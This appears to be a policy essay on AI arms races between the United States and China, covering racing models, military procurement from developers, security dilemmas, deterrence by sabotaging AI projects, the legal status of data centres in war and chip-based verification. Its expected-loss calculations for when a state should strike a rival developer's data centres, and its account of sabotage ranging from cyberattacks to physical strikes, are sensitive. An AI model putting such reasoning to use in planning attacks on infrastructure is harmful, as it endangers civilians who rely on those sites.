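Richardson's model does not include decision-making. He said that it described "what people would do if they did not stop to think". It also leaves out the choice to go to war, and Smith points out that unlimited growth in arms could end in bankruptcy instead. The evidence that arms races lead to war is mixed. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, cite one study in which most arms races made conflict more likely, but nuclear build-ups and races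 between bitter rivals did not.

Richardson tested his equations on the years before 1914. The lecture notes *Richardsonian Models of War Psychology* reproduce his figures, in which the defence budgets of France, Russia, Germany and Austria-Hungary rose from £199 million in 1909 to £289 million in 1913. He plotted each year's increase against the total. The points lay almost on a straight line whose slope implied that k was greater than a, but there were only four of them. Smith reports that later researchers found little evidence of stable equations of this kind. The equations fitted India and Pakistan fairly well from 1962 to 1997, but the pattern seems to have stopped holding around the time both countries tested nuclear weapons.

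Different causes can also produce the same growth in military spending. Two countries might both spend more because each reacts to the other, because each has a military-industrial complex that wants more work, or because both are reacting to a third country. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) describes how armies around the world moved money into autonomous systems after drones proved decisive in Ukraine. It argues that using AI in such wars speeds the technology's development and spread, which feeds arms racing between great powers. But some of the spending that looks like an American-Chinese race may instead come from both armies learning from the same war.

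### Racing at the expense of safety

In Richardson's model, states build more weapons but never neglect safety to get ahead. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) models a race in which teams can do so. Each of n teams has a capability drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety level builds the first powerful AI, which works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. Enmity, e, measures how much a team minds losing, from 0, where the team does not care who wins, to 1, where it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

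If no team knows anybody's capability, including its own, the chance of disaster is

1 − µ/(en)

or zero if µ is at least as large as en. With µ at 1.5 and e at 1, the chance is 25 per cent for two teams and 70 per cent for five. More information makes this worse. If each team learns its own capability, the chance rises to 50 per cent for two teams and 75 per cent for five. If the two teams also learn each other's, it reaches 52 per cent, because a leader that knows its rival is close behind cuts corners to stay ahead.

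Armstrong and colleagues recommend encouraging teams to merge, but this does not necessarily favour a single national project, because the risk depends on the enmity between teams (e) as well as their number (n). Suppose four companies compete with an enmity of 0.4, since they share investors and hire each other's engineers. With µ still at 1.5, the formula gives a 6 per cent chance of disaster. If governments absorb them into two national projects with an enmity of 1, the chance rises to 25 per cent, even though there are half as many teams.

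Emery-Xu and colleagues reached a different conclusion about information by letting luck affect who wins. In the earlier model, the highest score always wins. In theirs, a number m sets how decisive a small lead is. A lead of 0.2 gives a state about a 60 per cent chance of winning if m is 2, and 98 per cent if m is 20. They found that public knowledge of capabilities is safer than private knowledge unless m is high, because states often learn that they are far apart and compete less. Whether the Pentagon and China's army should want to know how good each other's models are therefore depends on how decisive a small lead in AI is in war, which nobody has measured.

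### Firms and states in newer models

Most recent models cover either companies or states. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, modelled three companies developing AI from the point where it can automate machine-learning engineering to the point where it surpasses human scientists in every field. They take 18 months when they race and 69 months under a common rule on how much computing goes to research. In his main case, removing the commercial contest before anything else closes more than 90 per cent of the gap in catastrophe risk between racing and the common rule.

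If this is right, military demand can add little speed, because the companies are already racing for commercial reasons. But Gan took the 18 months from another group's scenario and set the strength of the contest so that companies would race that fast, which partly builds in the result. The contest explains 44 per cent if the assumed risk is lower and the result is averaged over the order in which he removes the causes. The prize in his model could also include government favour.

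Gan applied the model to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed on 29 September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The accord does not limit speed, so in Gan's model each company still gains as much as before from going faster.

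Government money could make a race between companies safer or more dangerous. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) finds that extra resources for each company always bring artificial general intelligence sooner, but that the effect on existential risk reverses once the number of companies passes a certain point. According to UChicago Harris (2026), where two of the three economists work, extra resources may improve safety when there are few competitors, because each can then do more safety work as well as move faster. The economists also found that a cautious public project could lead private companies to slow down. The Pentagon's plans are not for a cautious project, since Hegseth has asked for speed.

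Models of how states behave lead to conflicting conclusions. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), the United States and China race even though both expect to lose by racing, because each fears the other will get there first. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) argues that self-interest could instead lead countries to a moratorium. An experiment offers some support for Richardson's idea of reaction. Participants in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) based their choices on what their opponent had just done and on who was ahead. They played a simplified game, so officials with advisers and budgets may behave differently.

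*AI Sovereignty* (2026) comes closest to combining the domestic and international levels. It traces how a nation's workers, electricity and computing build its AI power, and then how rival nations respond to each other's, but it has no numbers. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) notes that American companies currently have the strongest drive to build powerful AI, and that the government might simply buy it from them. None of these models covers the situation that matters here, in which companies compete inside two rival states whose armies buy from them.

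### The January 2026 strategy

Hegseth's memorandum of 9 January 2026, which ordered the any-lawful-use term, was also the Pentagon's new AI strategy. In it he described military AI as a race in which "speed wins", and told officials to treat moving too slowly as a greater risk than "imperfect alignment", meaning AI that does not reliably do what its users intend. He named seven projects, including one for drone swarms and one for AI agents that help plan and run battles, and set up a board that could waive internal rules slowing the projects down. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, this amounts to choosing a lower level of safety, s.

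The strategy shows that the Pentagon sees itself as racing, but not that developers caused this. Bowne quotes the Pentagon's 2018 AI strategy, which already warned that Chinese and Russian investment threatened to "erode our technological and operational advantages", at a time when few people had heard of large language models.

Competition between developers for business customers now affects how often the armed forces change their software, because Hegseth set a 30-day target for new models. When OpenAI and Anthropic rush to release a model first, the Pentagon has to test and install it sooner too. A ministry that built its own models could set a slower schedule, though under Hegseth it might not have.

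### How the Chinese army uses private firms

China's policy of military-civil fusion aims to remove the barriers between civilian and military research and industry. Xi Jinping made it a national strategy in 2015. Bowne says China can compel private firms to help its armed forces, while the United States mostly has to attract them.

Chinese military procurement appears less orderly in contract records. *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, Georgetown University, 2025) analysed more than 2,800 AI-related contract awards by the Chinese army from 2023 and 2024. State-owned defence groups and research institutes were among the biggest winners. But of the 338 organisations that won at least two contracts, about three-quarters were companies outside the traditional defence sector that reported no state ownership. The army advertised for suppliers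 and chose among them, much as the Pentagon does. The data come from public notices, so they exclude secret work, and counting contracts can make small suppliers look more important than they are.

An earlier Georgetown study, *Harnessed Lightning* (2021), found much the same in 343 Chinese army contracts from 2020, where most suppliers of AI equipment were private companies less than ten years old. The Pentagon signed its agreements with the frontier developers about five years later, so those agreements may have encouraged the Chinese army to buy from such companies but cannot have started the practice.

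Chinese developers probably restrain their army even less than American ones restrain the Pentagon. Reuters reported in October 2025 that about a dozen military tenders that year had referred to DeepSeek. Anyone can download DeepSeek's models, so an army can run them without the company's permission. The case in which developers weaken only one side's reaction, with the United States at 6.2 and its rival at 6.9, is therefore closer to reality than the case in which both settle at 5.

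The Chinese state also pays a larger share of AI development costs than the US government, which can rely more on private investment. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) describes state-guided investment funds, public spending on computing, and vouchers that make computing and data cheaper for companies. This support helps Chinese developers keep up.

### A lead measured in months

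The best American models have only a short lead over China's. If they were years ahead, China might give up the race or might become desperate to catch up. The Austrian Institute for International Affairs (oiip) describes a "rubber-band dynamic", in which open models have repeatedly caught up with the frontier within months. Sebastian Raschka, in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), calculated that on 3 December the best open model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed models on public sale. In October, the research group Epoch AI put the gap at six to seven months in cyber security, where it matters more to armed forces.

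A lead this short helps only a military that installs new models quickly. If the Pentagon takes 30 days to install a model whose lead lasts three months, it has about two months before anyone can download an equally good one. If it takes six months, the lead is gone before any soldier uses the model. ChatGPT took longer than that to reach the GenAI.mil portal after the Pentagon announced it. Hegseth's hurry makes sense if he wants an advantage from models that companies also sell to the public. But a two-month advantage may not be worth the risk of a badly tested model, which could justify less hurry. China's army also needs time to put a downloaded model to use, and benchmark scores are a poor measure of military value.

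The effect of open models on the race is uncertain. They give rivals a good idea of each other's capabilities, and Emery-Xu and colleagues' reasoning suggests that this lowers the risk unless small leads are decisive. Gan found that if every company published its discoveries at once, the race would slow to the pace it would have under a common rule, because nobody could get ahead. In practice, companies publish late and keep some work secret. He also notes that foreign rivals can read whatever they publish, so openness might slow the companies without slowing the states.

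### The US-China talks

Agreements between states could reduce the grievance term g or weaken the reaction k. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. After a Trump–Xi summit in September 2026, the United States announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for AI incidents, according to Axios. By 2 October Trump had rejected calls to work with China on AI safety (The Star, *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety*, 2026).

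The two presidents discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026) reports that Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" without giving details, and that China's account called for keeping AI "always under human control". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the presidents had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America noted that no written statement released after the talks included this agreement.

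If the Pentagon carried out what Bessent described, it would accept a limit close to one of the two it refused from Anthropic. A president can give up fully autonomous weapons in return for a promise from China, whereas a company's limit restricts only its own country. This is a reasonable argument for leaving such limits to governments, provided governments do agree on them.

An arms control agreement on military AI would be hard to verify. In *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, Fujimoto and Benz (2026) describe a treaty that banned one Soviet missile but allowed another that looked the same from outside. Inspectors told them apart by measuring neutrons from the warheads. No comparable instrument can show whether a human or software approved a strike. Fujimoto and Benz, who work at a US national laboratory, think it may be too early for AI arms control.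 They discuss another option, confidence-building measures such as states telling each other about their military AI research. Private companies now lead AI research, so governments would need developers' help even to describe what they were promising to limit.

### What dependence adds to rivalry

Rivalry between the two states would explain much of this even if neither military depended on developers. Both armies were buying AI before large language models became useful, both governments feared falling behind, and both could learn from the war in Ukraine. Commerce explains much of the rest. Within weeks of being excluded by the Pentagon, Anthropic announced Mythos, and its revenue kept growing. Losing its military customer did not visibly slow the company down, so military orders probably did not drive its research.

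Dependence has three more likely effects. It gives the armed forces models built with private money, on a scale that would strain even a trillion-dollar defence budget. It ties the military's timetable to the companies' release dates. It may also add to grievance, since Bego warns that closer ties between technology companies and armed forces could make countries distrust each other and push them to separate their industries. Developers' limits should weaken the reaction. But the Pentagon replaced Claude within months and other developers accepted looser terms, so k probably falls only slightly. On balance, the relationship probably speeds up the race somewhat, though rivalry and commerce matter more.

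Better evidence could change that judgement in either direction.

| Evidence | The relationship speeds the race if | The relationship slows the race if |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese military tenders | Orders for advanced models rise faster after each new Pentagon agreement | Orders level off after a developer wins a public limit |
| Pentagon programme records | Cheap commercial models led officials to start weapons they would not otherwise have funded | Officials dropped or delayed weapons because no capable supplier would help |
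| Developers' training plans | Military orders led a company to train a model sooner | Classified work took engineers and chips away from the next model |
| Talks between governments | Developers lobby against limits that both sides would accept | Developers help each side to check what the other has promised |

Researchers could examine the tenders first, because many are public. They could extend the Georgetown data to 2026 and compare the months before and after the Pentagon's agreements of July 2025 and May 2026. They would also need to track Chinese orders for equipment unrelated to AI. If those rose just as fast as orders for AI, the Pentagon's agreements with developers would be an unlikely cause of the increase.

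## Do rivals treat private developers as part of the state?

An arms race depends partly on what each government believes about the other's companies. If officials in Beijing assume that anything OpenAI or Google builds will soon serve the Pentagon, they may treat a product launch as a military advance, whatever the developer's contract allows. American officials may see Chinese developers the same way.

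### How a product launch can look like preparation for war

A security dilemma arises when one state's efforts to protect itself make another feel less safe. A country that builds missile defences may only want to survive an attack, but its neighbour has to consider that a well-defended country can also attack with less fear of retaliation. If the neighbour responds by building more missiles, both may end up less safe, even though neither wanted a war. The political scientist Robert Jervis argued in 1978 that the problem is worst when nobody can tell offensive preparations from defensive ones.

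Defensive and offensive AI models are hard to tell apart. A model that finds flaws in a bank's software for the bank to repair could find the same flaws for an attacker. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) adds that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, and that tests of its abilities are imprecise. Two governments could therefore disagree about who is ahead, and both could enter a confrontation expecting to win. Fear of a disarming first strike, even if unfounded, might also make states quick to shoot in a crisis.

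When a private company owns the model, a foreign analyst also has to guess whether the military will be able to use it. The Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic in March 2026 would have been a poor guide, since the National Security Agency was reportedly using the company's new Mythos model by May.

### What the Chinese army made of AlphaGo

In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program built by Google DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players. DeepMind is based in London, and its founders had reportedly made Google promise not to put its technology to military use. Nevertheless, the Chinese army held high-level seminars on the match, according to *AlphaGo and Beyond* (Kania, 2017). Kania wrote that the army had traditionally learned from other countries' wars, but this time a game had influenced its thinking. Some of its strategists concluded that AI could help command forces, and expected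 battles to become too fast for people to follow.

Xiao's 2025 doctoral thesis, *Three Papers on the International Political Economy of AI*, used more than 11,000 Chinese military publications to measure the Chinese military's reaction to DeepMind's AlphaGo. Xiao used the synthetic control method, which estimates what would have happened without an event by building a comparison from cases the event did not affect. The Chinese army's publications on AI increased significantly after AlphaGo's release. After reading the texts, Xiao concluded that the army took DeepMind's abilities as a signal of American power in AI.

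The increase alone would not show this. AlphaGo showed what neural networks could do, and Chinese officers might have studied it as closely if a Swiss university had built it. The texts are better evidence because they connect the company with the American state.

American officials make the same connection about China, as when the Pentagon listed the sensor maker Hesai as a Chinese military company. They have some grounds for it. Georgetown's CSET studied the Chinese army's AI contracts and found that firms reporting no state ownership won 764, more than any other type of supplier. Private companies also won most of the contracts to build DeepSeek-based tools for the army, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems*.

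### Proving limits on work that companies do

*Demonstrating Restraint* considers how the United States could convince rivals that it would not use very powerful AI to threaten their survival. Companies build the models, but most of the paper's proposals apply to the government because it can buy what companies build, it may grow closer to them, and rivals may believe in close links that do not exist. The paper cites Xiao's work on AlphaGo for the last reason. Because of this possible misperception, a company may not be able to reassure a rival state simply by staying out of defence work.

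Promises of restraint are also hard to believe. Suppose a preventive war would do the United States 50 units of harm, and a gesture that might avert one would do it 10. A restrained government would make the gesture, but so would an aggressive one that wanted to be left alone until its AI was ready. The rival therefore can't tell from the gesture which kind of government it faces. Even if a promise is honest, later officials may abandon it.

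One of the paper's proposals is to write respect for other countries' sovereignty into a model specification, the document that describes how a developer wants its model to behave. The developer would then train the model to refuse to help violate that sovereignty. After the D.C. Circuit's September ruling, a developer that added such a refusal without the government's agreement might be excluded. Anyone who holds the model's weights can also easily remove the refusal, so a rival would want proof that it was still in place.

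### A crisis in numbers

Suppose a state fears a loss of 100 if a rival's developer hands its army a decisive advantage. Striking the developer's data centres would cost 12 and would prevent the handover with probability 0.6. Let p be the chance of a handover if the state does nothing. Waiting then has an expected loss of 100p. Striking costs 12 for certain and leaves a 40 per cent chance of failure, so its expected loss is 12 + 40p. The state does better to strike if

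100p > 12 + 40p

This is true when p is above 20 per cent. *Demonstrating Restraint* has a similar formula in which fighting always prevents the loss. With these numbers, that formula would give a threshold of 12 per cent.

The state has to estimate p from what it knows about the developer. If it sees a 30 per cent chance that the developer will soon build such a model, it multiplies this by the chance that the army would get the model.

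| What the state believes | Chance that the army gets the model | p | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer avoids military work | 30% | 9% | Wait |
| It has a public contract with real limits | 60% | 18% | Wait |
| It works openly and closely with the army | 90% | 27% | Strike |
| Its ties are secret, with even odds that it avoids military work or works closely with the army | 60% | 18% | Wait |
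| A leak makes close work 75% likely | 75% | 22.5% | Strike |
| The company is simply part of the state | 100% | 30% | Strike |

Close, open military ties raise the estimate, but publishing real limits can keep it below the threshold. Secrecy can keep it low for a while, but after a leak, rivals will largely discount the developer's denials. Much of OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon is blacked out, so foreign analysts, like Americans, have to guess how strict its limits are. In the last row, the developer's conduct makes no difference. The AlphaGo evidence suggests that some Chinese military researchers' views were closer to this row than to the first.

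A loss of 12 is low for an attack on a nuclear power. If the strike also carried a 5 per cent chance of a nuclear war that the attacker valued at a loss of 1,000, its expected loss would rise to 62. The strike can prevent a loss of at most 60, so it would not be justified even if a handover were certain. The example therefore fits deniable sabotage better than a missile attack.

The feared loss of 100 is also questionable. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* assumes that whoever first controls human-level AI dominates everyone else, leaving the loser no credible way to retaliate. Rendall and colleagues note that the political scientist James Fearon doubts this, because countermeasures could keep nuclear forces safe even from superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). If surviving submarines kept the feared loss below 20, no value of p would justify a strike that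 brings a loss of 12.

### Deterrence by threat of sabotage

Some strategists want to use the threat of attacks on AI projects as a deterrent. Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, proposed mutual assured AI malfunction in early 2025 with Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, and Alexandr Wang, the founder of Scale AI. Under their proposal, states would threaten to sabotage any project that seemed about to give one country sole control of superintelligence. The sabotage could range from cyberattacks to physical strikes on data centres and their power supplies, according to IAPS's review of the debate, *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*.

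Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, defend the proposal by arguing that states would be tempted to attack rivals' AI projects anyway, because no government could trust a rival's promise to use superintelligence peacefully. Frontier data centres are also easy to attack, because they are large, give off a lot of heat and are hard to put underground. Hendrycks and Khoja therefore want states to make the threat more predictable by saying in advance what would provoke them, above all a large fleet of AIs designing their own successors without human involvement. States would begin with mild interference, escalate in steps, avoid drastic fortification of their data centres and eventually accept inspections.

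Critics doubt that AI deterrence would work like nuclear deterrence. Wildeford and Oscar Delaney point out in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that a nuclear attack crosses a line that everyone can recognise. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* argues that it is hard to see how far a rival's AI has advanced. The Modern War Institute essay draws a comparison with the first Soviet atomic test, which British and American weather planes detected by catching radioactive particles on paper filters. Some senior officials still did not believe it had happened. There is no comparable way to detect a model that a company has trained but not released.

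Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility makes any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without their proposal. They add that their scheme does not depend on retaliation, because states would sabotage a project to stop it, and that the fear of sabotage could deter even if nobody found out who was responsible. Their answer on visibility is only partly convincing, because although poor information weakens every approach, it does more damage than usual to one that depends on attacking at the right moment.

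Iskander Rehman, who wrote the Modern War Institute essay, and colleagues at RAND objected that giving up a project would leave a state about as badly off as having it sabotaged, so a determined state might carry on. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the threat of sabotage would still push it towards less risky methods and make it spend money on protection. David Abecassis warned that AIs might improve themselves within days or weeks, before anyone could respond, while Hendrycks and Khoja say most projections suggest months or years. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Refining MAIM* concludes that the proposal in its current form does not meet the standard conditions for stable deterrence.

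The scheme treats private developers as part of the state, since rivals would threaten a company's property to influence its government. The threat works only if the government can make the company stop. Washington can take a model off the market with an export letter, but it has no comparably simple way to stop a company from training a new one.

Companies also have ordinary reasons to protect their data centres, such as keeping out thieves. Hendrycks and Khoja would treat heavy fortification, combined with a refusal to negotiate, as confirmation of belligerent intentions. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) instead recommend making the whole AI industry resilient enough that attacking it achieves little. In the example, if protection cut a strike's chance of success from 60 to 30 per cent, the threshold would rise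 from 20 to 40 per cent. But protection takes time to build, and a nervous rival might strike before it was finished. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr would combine resilience with mutual restraint and assurances, which might make such an early strike less likely.

### When a data centre becomes a lawful target

Commercial data centres have already been attacked in wartime. In early March 2026, in the first days of the war with Iran, Amazon reported that drones had hit two of its data centres in the United Arab Emirates. A nearby strike also damaged one of its sites in Bahrain. Iran's Fars news agency linked the Bahrain attack to the support it said such centres give to the enemy's military and intelligence work. Outsiders cannot easily check whether the centres provide this support, because cloud companies do not publish which customers' work runs in which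 building.

A privately owned building can be a lawful target under the law of war. The 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions counts an object as a lawful target if its nature, location, purpose or use makes an effective contribution to military action, and if destroying it would offer a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. Neither the United States nor Iran has ratified the protocol, but states widely accept this definition as customary law.

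A data centre that runs targeting software for an air force at war would very probably pass both tests, but one that serves only banks and shops would not, even if its owner sells to the Pentagon elsewhere. A site where a developer trains a commercial model that the army might later license is a harder case. "Purpose" covers intended future use but not use that is merely possible, and the advantage of destroying the site may be too remote to count as definite. The United States defines military objectives more broadly than most states do, and includes some objects that sustain an enemy's war effort economically. An enemy could use the same reasoning to justify attacking American data centres.

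An attack on a lawful target can still be illegal if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military advantage. Suppose the military uses 2 per cent of a site's computers to plan air strikes and the rest serve hospitals and payment systems. A cyberattack on the military part might be lawful even if a missile strike was not, and the attacker must choose the less harmful method if it is feasible. The company's staff remain civilians, and an enemy may not target them unless they take a direct part in the fighting. An engineer who works on live operations at a combatant command might come close to taking a direct part.

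These rules apply once a war has begun. In peacetime the UN Charter forbids force except in self-defence or with the Security Council's approval, and most lawyers would probably consider it unlawful to attack a data centre whose model might one day help an army. Hendrycks and Khoja expect sabotage to become more accepted as governments come to understand the stakes.

Renting commercial computing can therefore endanger civilians by putting military work in buildings they rely on. The Pentagon's planned AI Arsenal would move some of that work to government sites, although those sites would show rivals how much the Pentagon expects from AI. The Modern War Institute essay suggests that the United States may need to declare some private laboratories off limits in a conflict. If the declaration made rivals fear retaliation, and this raised the cost of a strike in the example from 12 to 30, the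 threshold would rise to 50 per cent. But rivals would also learn from the declaration that Washington considers those laboratories part of its defences, which might raise p.

### What allies learned in June 2026

Allies have also seen how much control Washington has over its developers. When the June export letter led Anthropic to withdraw two models worldwide, businesses and government users in allied countries lost access without warning and had no contractual remedy, as Woodward and Rogoyski report. They conclude that the state that produces frontier AI grants access as a privilege and can withdraw it within days, without regard to alliances. Before relying on Anthropic for cyber defence, an ally that had regarded it as an ordinary supplier now has reason to ask what Washington might do.

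This need not drive allies away. Suppose an ally would lose 100 if its access were suddenly cut off, and a backup model costing 5 a year would reduce that loss to 30. The backup is worth buying if the ally puts the yearly chance of a cut-off above 5/70, or about 7 per cent. If giving up the American model altogether would mean losing 20 a year in performance, the ally should keep both the model and the backup unless it puts that chance above 50 per cent. After one cut-off, many allies may put it between 7 and 50 per cent.

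Woodward and Rogoyski recommend that smaller states hedge in this way by negotiating guarantees of access, running models on computers they control, keeping open models in reserve and pooling resources with their neighbours. They also caution that the danger is mostly in the future, since basic security failings still account for most successful intrusions. The damage to trust matters sooner for plans such as Belfield's allied partnership, because allies would now presumably want firmer guarantees of access before paying.

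### Chips that could vouch for how they are used

Rivals might accept evidence from hardware that they would not accept from a government or a company. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) proposes adding a second processor to each advanced AI chip, inside a tamper-resistant case. This processor could produce verifiable reports of what the chip had done, or block uses that an agreement forbids.

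Each side would worry that the other had hidden a weakness in the chip's design. People have long suspected the National Security Agency of weakening two American encryption standards, for example. Aarne and Petrie suggest that rival blocs could design the chip's security together, or that each could supply its own security processor, with the chip locking if the two gave different results. Inspectors would watch the factories and examine a random sample of finished chips.

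Sampling works much better against cheating that requires many compromised chips than against cheating that requires only one. If inspectors examine one chip in 1,000, they have about a 63 per cent chance of catching at least one from a batch of 1,000 compromised chips (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰), and about 95 per cent for a batch of 3,000. A state would need many such chips to train a forbidden frontier model. But a single compromised chip might be enough to copy a model out of the protected system, and inspectors would have only a 0.1 per cent chance of catching it.

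Imperfect checks could still calm a crisis. Suppose the fearful state starts with p at 27 per cent, and inspections that would reveal preparations for a handover 80 per cent of the time find nothing. By Bayes' rule, its estimate falls to

(0.27 × 0.2) / (0.27 × 0.2 + 0.73)

This is about 7 per cent, well below the threshold for a strike. If the inspections would reveal the preparations just 20 per cent of the time, the estimate falls only to about 23 per cent, and striking still looks better.

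*Demonstrating Restraint* cites a projection that the technology may take several years to develop. Companies already own a great many chips without it. A rival would have to believe that no large data centre was missing from the register. Developers would also have to accept equipment that might expose their trade secrets.

Even a perfect record of training would not show who receives the finished model. A developer could train a model openly for business customers and later pass a copy to the army. Detecting that transfer would require verification on the military's classified computers, where governments are least willing to admit foreign inspectors or equipment.
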